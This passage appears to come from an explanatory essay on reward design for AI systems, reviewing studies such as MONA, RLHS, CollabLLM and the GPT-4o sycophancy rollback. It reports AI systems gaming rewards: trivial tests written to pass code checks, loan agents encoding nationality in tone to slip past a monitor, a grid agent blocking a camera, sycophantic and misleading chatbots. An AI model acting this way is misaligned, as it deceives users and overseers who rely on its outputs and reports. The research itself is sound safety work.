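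*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gathered the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who mostly thought such reversals were rare. At Netflix, an analysis of 200 experiments found that the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months in 95% of cases. Microsoft reported that it could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

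The exceptions are informative, because several involve the quality of what the system recommends:

- Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users. The terms that mattered most had held back clickbait and low-quality pages full of advertising. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.
- YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group.
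- Facebook cut notifications to the relevant ones. Users spent less time on the site at first and more after a year.

A system trained to maximise one month's activity would have learned to drop Facebook's quality terms, so even rare reversals can matter a great deal in training.

The reassuring figures also cover a limited range. Netflix's comparison stops at two months, and Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence on longer periods is scarce. Platforms usually stop an experiment early if it goes badly, so the long experiments are not a representative sample. The outcomes are mostly activity and retention, and users can be active and keep returning without being glad they spent the time.

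*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) went further and trained a policy on a surrogate index to choose discounts for newspaper subscribers, aiming to raise revenue over 18 months. The policy did better than existing practice, while one trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably do so. Sigerson and colleagues add that the results were similar to those of a policy trained on actual long-term revenue, though the comparison had little statistical power. This is encouraging for surrogate indices, but a policy that can only choose a discount has far fewer ways to exploit its predictor than a tutor that writes its own hints.

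### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

OpenAI had trouble with an even quicker surrogate, a user's reaction to a single reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

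Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had weakened its primary reward signal. OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

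*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI launched it after users rated it well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on randomly chosen users. Those tests, like the added reward, depended on what users liked at the time, so they were unlikely to reveal that the reward was misleading.

This explanation comes from OpenAI itself, which describes harmful behaviour but gives no figure for any long-term effect on users. The episode shows that immediate approval can lead training away from what a developer wants, but not how strongly approval is related to users' later wellbeing.

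### Getting stuck at a useful step

Developers often reward a step on the way to a goal because the goal is reached too rarely to provide much feedback. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how this reward can make a policy stay at the step instead of going on to the goal.

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

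Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on averages a reward of about 0.97 per turn. Now suppose the designer knows that the intermediate step leads to the goal, and so gives it a reward of 5 instead of −1. Always trying to move on then averages about 1.03 per turn, but staying at the step gives 5 per turn. The agent stays, and by the designer's real standard it gets −1 every turn, the worst possible result.

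With these numbers, any payment above 0.99 traps the agent, even though 0.99 is less than 1% of the reward for the goal. A payment of 0.5 would not trap it. Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers rewards that mix the true reward with the value of a state, which is the further reward the designer can expect from that state. For any fixed share of value in the mixture, however small, the best policy under the mixed reward gets stuck if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

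Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make a real task vulnerable. The agent can rarely return to states that give high reward, and it can often return to states that are useful along the way but give little reward themselves. The tutor's task has both, because a pupil no longer needs the tutor once she has mastered equations but can come close to understanding them many times before that. If the tutor earns reward for every sign of progress, it may earn the most by keeping her from mastering them. The paper describes a similar hypothetical case, an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The therapist earns reward each time a patient briefly resists a compulsion, so it never builds up to the longer periods needed for a cure.

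A real case comes from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a reward model learned from human feedback climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. People prefer a clip that ends in a promising position, and the usual learning method counts what they hope will happen next as reward already earned. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an alternative that estimates the reward within a clip separately from the value of the position where it ends. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real reward models to fit their definition only loosely.

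The trap also depends on adding up rewards over many steps. If the company trained the tutor myopically, scoring each hint only by the late result the company expects to follow, the tutor would gain nothing by holding a pupil back. The company could also reward changes in the predicted outcome instead of its level. The tutor would then get no reward while the prediction stayed the same, and would lose any reward for raising the prediction if it fell back again.

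### Game scores and replayed outcomes

*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses this second remedy in Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build cities and develop technologies over hundreds of turns. The game's running score can be misleading as an early reward, because a player who invests in growth may have a low score now and a high one later.

Liu and colleagues measured how often the current score is misleading in eight games. They compared pairs of positions whose eventual results clearly differed, and called a pair a scoreboard trap if the position with the higher current score led to the worse result. Traps made up 8% of pairs in backgammon, 26% under Freeciv's default rules and 68% in Othello. In Freeciv, the share fell from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 8% in the last tenth.

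They then built CivHarness, a program that saves a Freeciv position and plays it forward several times, with the game's built-in computer players making the moves. The average final score measures how good the position was. They made 10,800 labelled pairs of positions from these results and from the final scores of games played by the agent they were training. They used the pairs to train CivTelescope, a language model with 7 billion parameters that reads descriptions of two positions and predicts which will finish better.

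CivTelescope was right on 77.5% of traps from games it had not seen. Five leading general-purpose models were right on 26% to 34%, and warning them that scores can mislead raised this only to 32% to 38%. Any model that relies on the score will do worse than chance on traps, because they are by definition the cases where the score misleads. If traps make up 26% of all pairs, the reported figures imply an overall accuracy of about 85% for CivTelescope, 69% for the best general-purpose model and 74% for the score alone.

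On a smaller set of pairs, a judge trained on labels from replayed outcomes got 61% of traps right, while an otherwise identical judge trained on labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the general-purpose models, got 39%.

To use CivTelescope as a reward, Liu and colleagues had it compare each position with four others whose final scores they knew, then converted its answers into a predicted final score. The agent, an 8-billion-parameter language model, earned reward for raising this prediction, and the reward was corrected at the end of the game using the actual final score. The agent trained in four phases, in which games began with 20, 40, 80 and finally all 120 turns left to play. The table shows how much its average final score rose in each phase, in points.

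| Turns left at the start | Reward: final score only | Reward: running score | Reward: CivTelescope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 7.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 80 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 8.9 |
| 120 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 2.8 |

CivTelescope was clearly best in only one phase. For the full game, Liu and colleagues also tried combined rewards, which used the running score or the final result early and CivTelescope later. The combined rewards gained about 5.2 points in the last phase, slightly more than the running score alone did.

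By the end of training, the differences had mostly disappeared. In full games, agents averaged 23.2 points after training on final scores, 23.3 with the running score, 23.4 with the better combined reward and 21.3 with CivTelescope alone, compared with 7.4 for the untrained model. In the agent's own games, the running score also ranked positions more accurately than CivTelescope at every stage, partly because much of what counts towards the current score still counts at the end. The study is good evidence for training a judge on real outcomes, but weaker evidence that such a judge is a better reward over a whole game.

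The tutor company could not copy the method directly, because it cannot save a pupil and replay her next two years. Liu and colleagues also kept updating the four comparison positions with results from the agent's recent games, because a fixed set stops distinguishing between positions as the agent improves. They could do this because a game can supply new final results whenever researchers need them.

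### Why training can break a valid surrogate

A surrogate that worked well for earlier teaching can fail once the company trains the tutor on it, even if nobody falsifies a score and pupils learn in the same way as before. Suppose pupils can pass the one-month test either by understanding equations or by memorising procedures. Two years later, 80% of those who understood pass the late test, compared with 30% of those who memorised and 20% of those who failed the one-month test. Training the tutor doesn't change these rates, but it changes how many pupils are in each group.

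| | Earlier teaching | Trained tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the early test by understanding | 45% | 30% |
| Pass the early test by memorising | 5% | 60% |
| Fail the early test | 50% | 10% |
| Predicted late pass rate | 47.5% | 69.5% |
| Actual late pass rate | 47.5% | 44% |

In the old data, 75% of pupils who passed the early test also passed the late one, because nearly all of them understood the material. The predictor applies the same 75% rate to the trained tutor's pupils, most of whom memorised. The predicted outcome rises by 22 percentage points, while the actual outcome falls by 3.5. This is an example of Goodhart's law and, in Athey and colleagues' terms, a failure of comparability.

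In their formula, the resulting error depends on how far the link between early and late results has shifted and on how strongly the treatment moves the early results. If a new hint style barely changes test scores, even a large shift causes little error. Training makes the problem worse because it selects the hints that move the scores most.

Sigerson and colleagues give an example from online platforms. In past experiments, activity after 7 days may have predicted activity after 60 days. If a team then sends every user a notification every 7 days, 7-day activity rises but no longer predicts 60-day activity as it did before. Sigerson and colleagues also found broad agreement that surrogates work well only for experiments of the same type, and that even those can go out of date as the experiments change.

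A second early measurement, such as problems in an unfamiliar format, would help the tutor company separate pupils who understood from those who memorised. Athey and colleagues make the same point about using several tests to limit "teaching to the test". But if the company adds the new problems to the reward, training will also favour whatever raises that score. The company could instead leave them out of the reward and use them as a check.

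Taking more measurements in the first month can't capture the tutor's later effects. Prentice's criterion suits a treatment that ends before the early measurement, such as a short course. But a pupil may keep using the tutor for two years, and each later lesson can affect the outcome without affecting the one-month test. Sigerson and colleagues list permanent changes of this kind among the unsolved problems in their field.

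They also conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment for checking a surrogate, and that even a few such experiments are valuable. The company could keep one random group of pupils on a fixed version of the tutor for the full two years and another on an older version. The results would come too late to improve that version, but they would show whether the one-month test had ranked the two versions correctly.

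## An overseer's expectations and simulated hindsight as reward

A company can base the tutor's reward on an experienced teacher's judgment of each hint, without waiting even a month for a test. Two training methods use such judgments, but they seem to conflict. In one, the overseer judges each action before it has any consequences. In the other, evaluators judge only after seeing simulated consequences, because an AI system can persuade people to expect too much.

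### Short-sighted training, far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method that relies on foresight, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. David Lindner, who worked on the method at Google DeepMind, defended it on AXRP.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over a whole series of actions. If the tutor takes action a₀ in situation x₀, then a₁ in x₁ and so on, the algorithm favours actions that raise

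r(x₀, a₀) + γ r(x₁, a₁) + γ² r(x₂, a₂) + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. MONA drops every term after the first and adds the overseer's approval, so the policy maximises

rᴵ(x, a) + rᴬ(x, a).

The term rᴵ is the action's immediate reward, which is often zero for a single hint. The term rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects.

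The method is meant to stop reward hacks that take several steps, where one action sets up a reward that a later action collects. Suppose the tutor writes a quiz on Monday and prepares pupils for it until Friday. The teacher scores the quiz itself at 0.8 if it is thorough and 0.7 if it is easy. Pupils average 0.6 on the thorough quiz and 0.95 on the easy one. Ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting adds the two scores, so it favours the easy quiz by 1.65 to 1.4. MONA uses only the teacher's score to train Monday's choice, so the tutor writes the thorough quiz. This works even if the teacher doesn't spot the trick, as long as she scores the easy quiz slightly lower.

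Farquhar and colleagues make this precise with a causal influence diagram, a drawing of which variables affect which. An agent has an incentive to control any variable on a path from its action to something it is rewarded for. In ordinary reinforcement learning, these variables include every later situation and reward, but under MONA they are only the current situation, the immediate reward and the approval. The tutor therefore still has an incentive to make today's hint look better to the teacher than it is. Removing the incentive to control later situations and rewards also doesn't guarantee good behaviour over many steps, because a policy can carry out the first half of a hack for other reasons, or may have learned the habit before this training began.

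### Trivial tests and coded loan summaries

Farquhar and colleagues ran a programming version of the quiz example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A separate copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them but did badly on better tests the agent had never seen. Agents trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

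Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Lindner why MONA had worked here, since a rater who likes easy and thorough tests equally gives the agent no reason to write thorough ones. Lindner agreed that training would then favor neither kind. He thought the rating model had in practice given higher ratings to more comprehensive tests, without being instructed to, and said his team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA needs an overseer who prefers honest work, though a slight preference was apparently enough in this task.

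In another experiment, the model accepted or rejected invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore be right in only about 70% of cases.

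Ordinary reinforcement learning produced agents that did better than that, while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents had learned to convey nationality through tone. One applicant was a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The agent commended her low debt in its rewrite, but when the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it warned that she had very little income to spare. Changing the nationality label made the ordinary agents' decisions much less accurate but made no difference to agents trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

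These results are better evidence about the effect of cutting the link between steps than about the quality of the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agents still hid it. The loan task was also an easy test of the approval. Lindner told Filan that each application held only five to ten relevant facts and that the rewrite had no length limit, so the model could copy most of them.

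Farquhar and colleagues tested foresight more directly in a small grid game. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both and earn twice the reward. The approval signal was the future reward that a well-behaved policy would expect from each position, plus varying amounts of random noise. With accurate approval, an agent trained one step at a time did the task properly, while agents that planned many steps ahead blocked the camera. With noisy approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to succeed. Even with a lot of noise, some planning horizon gave good performance without blocking the camera, but a developer can find that horizon only by recognising the hack when it appears.

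### Six ways to produce the approval

The approval can come from many sources, and Farquhar and colleagues list six, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task herself. The teacher approves a hint if it would help her, taking over from there, to get the pupil through the late test.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the AI system carries on. She can then approve a plan that she could not have carried out herself, as long as she sees why it helps. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and their main experiments used it.
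3. A more powerful predictor makes the forecast. The company might open a prediction market or commission a team of researchers.
4. The overseer really does finish the task, in an accurate simulator or in the world, and her result determines the approval. This rules out hacks that she would almost never carry out, but the AI system may be able to nudge her into completing one unawares.
5. The AI system finishes the task in a simulator. If the simulator is perfect, the incentives are much the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. If it isn't, the system at least gains nothing by exploiting features of the real world that the simulator lacks.
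6. The AI system finishes the task in the real world and the overseer passes on the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name.

Further down the list, approval depends more on what the action leads to and less on whether the overseer understands why it should work. This tends to raise the system's reward, including reward from hacks. Farquhar and colleagues have not tested the whole ordering, but they did test what happens when results influence the approval. In the loan task, they scored each rewrite by the decision that a frozen copy of the model, which was no longer being trained, made from it. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewrite, and the frozen copy detected it. The hack came back even though training still covered only one step at a time.

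### Traders who see what the overseer misses

Farquhar and colleagues use the loan task to explain why a prediction market ranks below an overseer's own judgment. Suppose traders can buy a contract that pays 1 if the loan decision turns out to be correct. After a clean rewrite, the price should be about 0.70. If some traders have noticed that gloomy wording means an English applicant, they will bid the price up towards 1 when a rewrite uses that code. The overseer passes on the extra 0.30 as approval without ever learning what the traders noticed, and so trains the agent to hide nationality in its summaries.

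Nobody in this example makes a bad forecast. In the notation used earlier, the error e is close to zero, and a proper scoring rule would pay the traders well. The fault is in Y, the recorded outcome, because it rewards a kind of decision that the designers wanted to forbid. A better predictor passes that fault on more faithfully. The tutor could run into the same trouble if the late test always used one format. Traders who noticed that the tutor had begun to drill that format would rightly bid up its hints, though pupils might be unable to solve an equation in any other form. (Traders whose prices steer decisions also have incentives of their own, which is a separate problem.)

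Filan described the dangerous position as a middle zone of knowledge, in which the overseer can tell that a plan will earn high reward but not how. She won't approve the plan if she doesn't see that it will earn high reward, or if she also sees the objectionable way it will do so. Lindner thought that a person imagining the future would seldom be in this middle position, though he agreed that a market could put her there. Filan suggested that it could also arise when the AI system hands the job to a company or a computer program. The overseer may be confident that the company will hit its profit target without being able to foresee how.

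### What myopic training gives up

Critics of myopic training object that the overseer's competence limits the policy's. Top players at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol was a blunder, but later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would have made such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. They describe this as a trade-off for safety, because preventing a policy from learning harmful strategies beyond human understanding also prevents it from learning excellent ones. In 2025 they did not recommend making this trade-off for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacks.

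The loss may be smaller than the example suggests. Filan, who follows computer Go, pointed out that Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it, and that some other puzzling moves by Go programs make sense after about ten more moves. Lindner replied more generally that people can recognise good ideas they would not have had themselves. He often reads a student's research proposal and thinks someone should certainly carry it out, but he would never have come up with it.

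Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA can improve on an expert. If the approval for an action is exactly the future reward the expert would earn after it, the policy always picks the action that would be best if the expert then took over. By a standard theorem, this policy earns at least as much as the expert does. The tutor would therefore teach at least as well as the teacher whose expectations it learned from, provided those expectations were accurate. This is only one round of improvement, however. If the company then used the improved tutor's own expected future reward as the approval, and kept repeating the process, it would be running policy iteration, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the incentive to hack over many steps would return. To find out how far one round can go, Filan proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgments and measuring how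 much better than the amateur it became.

Critics also doubt that myopic training makes an agent any safer. For any approval function M, there is a reward function

R(x, a, x′) = M(x, a) − γ max M(x′, a′)

under which an ordinary agent has the same best policy. Here x′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in it. An agent that wants approval for good long-term plans may therefore need to do the same planning as one that wants good long-term results. Defenders accept this, but reply that mistakes have different effects in the two cases. Suppose the designers have accidentally attached a reward of 100 to some rare situation ten steps away. An ordinary agent will give up small rewards at every step to get there. A myopic agent will set out only if the overseer likes the first step for some other reason.

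This defence is weaker if the overseer's imagination can mislead her. Filan asked Lindner about an argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in which a system writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book. If the book she imagines contains pro-AI propaganda, she will approve of the opening if the propaganda wins her over or if she merely expects the book to sell. Lindner agreed that a policy could do very well under MONA by exploiting this, but he thought training was unlikely to find such a policy because small steps towards it would usually go unrewarded.

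Filan then invented a case in which they would. An AI chemist happens to make a substance that leaves people slightly woozy and pleased. The overseer foresees that she will like the product and approves the next, slightly stronger version. Lindner's only answer was to ask how often such cases would arise. An overseer could avoid some of them by predicting in less detail. But critics reply that she has to predict a plan in detail to supervise it well, and that a prediction detailed enough to judge a rocket design is probably detailed enough to reproduce a persuasive argument.

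### Judging after simulated consequences

A single false answer can sway people much more easily than a book that doesn't exist yet, like the one that sways Ngo's overseer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this susceptibility is a general weakness of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rating at the end of a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen next, and the conversation has shaped that expectation. Their remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), postpones the rating until the evaluator has seen a simulation of what the user would do and how it would turn out.

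Suppose a customer wants a television that can show 3D films, and the chatbot advising her can't tell from the product data whether a certain model can. Her utility is 1 if she buys a set that can, −1 if she buys one that can't, and 0 if she buys nothing. If the chatbot assures her that this model can, she may be 95% sure and expect a utility of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If it admits that it doesn't know, she buys nothing and expects 0. Training on her expectations therefore rewards the unfounded assurance. Now suppose the reward comes from a world model that simulates the purchase without access to the conversation, so the chatbot's assurance can't affect its estimate. If it gives the set a 30% chance of having the feature, the assurance earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, which is less than the 0 for admitting ignorance.

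Liang and colleagues support the method with a theorem about how far into the future the evaluator needs to see. Suppose she compares two conversations after seeing N steps of what followed each. Let ΔR be the true difference in total reward and β a number that measures how reliably she picks the better option. The probability that she prefers the one conversation to the other then lies within the range

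σ(β(ΔR ± γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ))),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step. The margin of error shrinks exponentially as N grows. With monthly steps, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is 9 with no hindsight, about 2.5 with a year of it and about 0.7 with two years. For the tutor, though, a year of hindsight would reveal nothing about the late test, because the one result that matters comes in month 24.

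The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that later rewards count for less, that the evaluator's choices follow the logistic formula, and that she sees what really happens. It bounds the error from stopping the simulation early, but not the error from simulating the wrong events. Liang and colleagues nevertheless claim that the result still holds if the AI system's own world model supplies the outcomes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeat the claim in *RLHS*, the version in the Findings of the computational linguistics conference ACL 2026. The claim rests on a separate argument that, although a world model may be wrong, the chatbot can't make it less accurate by lying if the conversation isn't part of its input.

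### Results from a simulated shop

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS mainly in a simulated shop. A customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and chooses among three products or buys nothing. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. A 70-billion-parameter language model, Llama 3.1, served as the customer, the judge and the world model. The true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for a product that fails the requirement. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

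The researchers trained Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, on ratings given before or after the simulated outcome. In one version, Llama 2 also replaced the larger model as the world model. The average results with online reinforcement learning are below, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 0.97 | −0.71 |
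| Hindsight from the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight from the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings produced a chatbot that nearly always pleased its customers but usually sold them the wrong product. The customers' true utility was negative under immediate ratings and positive with hindsight from either world model, at 0.18 and 0.12, though these scores are not far above the 0 that customers would have scored by buying nothing. Training on the shop also affected honesty elsewhere. On a set of hallucination tests, a related chatbot's average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

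In a test with real people, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online and gave each a shopping task with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service, learned whether the product they had chosen met the requirement, and then rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the truth | 2.65 | 3.71 |
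| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differ, so a company looking only at those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The study is good evidence that immediate ratings can fail to reveal a bad answer, but it involved no long delay. Participants typically finished in about five minutes, and the outcome was a product fact that the researchers had known from the start.

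A chatbot trained with hindsight could also mislead customers about products they didn't buy. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A ($950) and B ($770) both had them, and the data for option C did not specify. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that C had them. The one trained with hindsight said that A was the only suitable option and left out B. The customer bought A and had no reason to complain, because it did have adjustable racks. Liang and colleagues attribute this to partial hindsight, in which evaluators learn how the chosen product turned out but not what the other products were like.

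### Is the system's own world model enough?

The result with the chatbot's own world model is encouraging, since a company might not have a better model. But the simulated outcomes in the shop depended on little more than whether a product had a certain feature. The independence argument also covers only what the chatbot says, and the chatbot can still influence what the customer does. If the world model wrongly believes that one brand always meets the requirement, the chatbot can earn more reward by steering every customer to that brand. Training would select for this repeated error just as it would for the overrated praise in the earlier example.

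The tutor poses a harder problem. What the chatbot says doesn't change whether a television has 8K resolution, but what the tutor says now affects whether a pupil can solve equations in two years. A simulator therefore needs the tutor's hint to predict its effect, and a hint that sounds clearer than it is can mislead the simulator much as it would mislead a teacher. The company could withhold the tutor's claims about how well the lesson is going, but the simulator would still need the lesson itself.

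### Foresight against hindsight

MONA and RLHS mostly address different failures. MONA removes the incentive to build up a hack over many steps, but it does nothing about a single misleading answer that persuades the overseer, and Farquhar and colleagues say it can't solve sycophancy. Lindner told Filan that ordinary RLHF is much like MONA, because developers usually optimise one response at a time. On that view, the shop chatbot with a true utility of −0.71 shows what can go wrong within one step when the overseer's foresight is easy to sway.

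RLHS addresses that persuasion by bringing consequences back into the reward, which is what Farquhar and colleagues warn against. They discuss RLHS and cite their frozen decision-maker as an example of how hindsight can fail. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they would keep the overseer's feedback forward-looking and make her harder to fool in other ways, such as by giving her AI assistance.

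The better method for a task depends largely on whether the designers trust the outcome measure more than the overseer's expectations. In the shop, hindsight helped because the simulated outcome was close to what the customer wanted and her expectations were easy to inflate. In the loan task, the recorded outcome favoured discrimination, so feedback based on it brought the discrimination back.

The tutor company has reason to worry about both. Its late test is a fairly good measure, but a tutor could drill pupils on the test's format, and the company's teachers may overrate friendly explanations. As a compromise, the company could show a teacher how a simulated pupil who has been given a hint handles the next problem alone, ask her how she expects the pupil to be doing in two years, and use her answer to train the tutor on that hint only. The tutor would then gain nothing by setting up easy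 rewards for later lessons, but it could still exploit mistakes in how the simulated pupil responds.

The company would also have to decide how much teaching counts as one step. Lindner advises choosing the longest step in which the system could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that nobody can undo. For a maths tutor, that might be a whole lesson, which would give the teacher more evidence to judge than a few lines of text but also give the tutor more opportunity to prepare something she would miss.

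## Simulated users as a source of reward

A language model that plays the pupil can try one problem after a hint, but it can also reply to everything the tutor writes until the lesson ends. The company can then base the reward for a hint on how the whole lesson turned out. It can also replay the lesson from the same point with a different hint, which is impossible with a real pupil.

### CollabLLM, step by step

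*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used simulated users to correct chatbots' common habit of answering vague requests immediately instead of asking what the user means. Chatbots learn this habit because developers usually reward each reply separately. A clarifying question scores poorly by itself because it contains no answer, and it helps only later in the conversation.

Each training conversation has a goal, g, such as an article that the user wants to end up with. The simulated user knows the goal, and the chatbot has to find it out. A reply earns its reward in five steps:

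1. The chatbot samples a reply, m, to the conversation so far, h.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user and responds. Its prompt tells it to make little effort, start with vague requests and sometimes make mistakes. The conversation continues for up to two more turns.
3. The program goes back to the same reply and repeats the simulation until it has three continuations.
4. A scoring function rates each conversation from beginning to end.
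5. The average of the three scores becomes the reward for m.

This average estimates

E[R(h, m, continuation | g)],

where R is the score of the whole conversation. R adds a measure of task success to a rating of how engaging the conversation was, which another language model gives on a scale from 0 to 1. It then subtracts a penalty of up to 1 for the amount of text the user had to read and write.

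In one example, a user asked for a program to split a text file into words. One reply gave code immediately, based on a guess that the user wanted everything in lower case with common words removed. Another asked what the user needed. A language model that rated the replies separately for helpfulness rated the code higher. The question did better in the simulated continuations, because the user's answers led to a program that passed all its tests.

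CollabLLM is close to the fifth source of approval that Farquhar and colleagues list, in which the AI system finishes the task in a simulator. The chatbot can therefore earn reward by preparing for later turns, even in ways that work only on the simulated user.

Three continuations would give the tutor company a very noisy signal. Suppose one hint gives a simulated pupil a 52% chance of passing the late test and another gives her 50%. With three simulated results for each, the better hint scores higher 36% of the time, the worse one scores higher 33% of the time, and the rest are ties. Running more simulations would reduce this noise, but it would not help if the simulated pupil learns differently from a real one.

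### Results with simulated and real users

Wu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and compared it with the original model, both with and without a prompt to ask questions. The table gives results with simulated users for the version that did best on most measures.

| | Untrained | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the intended article (0 to 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
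| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct maths answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity when writing articles (0 to 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Interactivity improved the most, as expected, since the training reward included a similar rating. GPT-4o-mini played the user in both training and testing, so these results could partly reflect adaptation to that simulator.

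The test with real people is therefore more important. Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three chatbots. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. About 57% of CollabLLM's users rated their finished document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39% of the untrained model's users.

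The trained chatbot also asked some unnecessary questions. On a separate question-answering test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. One participant complained that it had asked for information they had already given.

### Too polite, too clear and too patient

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (September 2025) described direct comparisons of simulated and human users as scarce. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a large one in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The same AI agent served every customer. The table compares people with GPT-4o.

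| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers tended to give more details at once than people did, and when something went wrong, they politely changed approach while people complained. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulators also gave higher ratings. On the customer survey, GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale, though it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

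A simulated user's leniency would do little harm in training if it raised every reply's score equally, because the algorithm learns from the differences between scores. But an agent trained with simulated customers who volunteer everything at the start isn't rewarded for asking questions, so it has no incentive to learn how. Similarly, a tutor trained with simulated pupils who always explain where they are stuck wouldn't learn how to find out.

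Automatic checks of task success often disagreed with people's judgments. People said the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes. Some of this disagreement may come from known errors in the benchmark, and some may arise because customers could not see whether the agent had changed the right booking.

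The people in this study were role-playing, and people with a real flight to change might be even less patient. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. The simulators missed some real behaviours and produced others that real users did not. Combining pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour was a first step towards closing the gap.

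### Models trained to act as users

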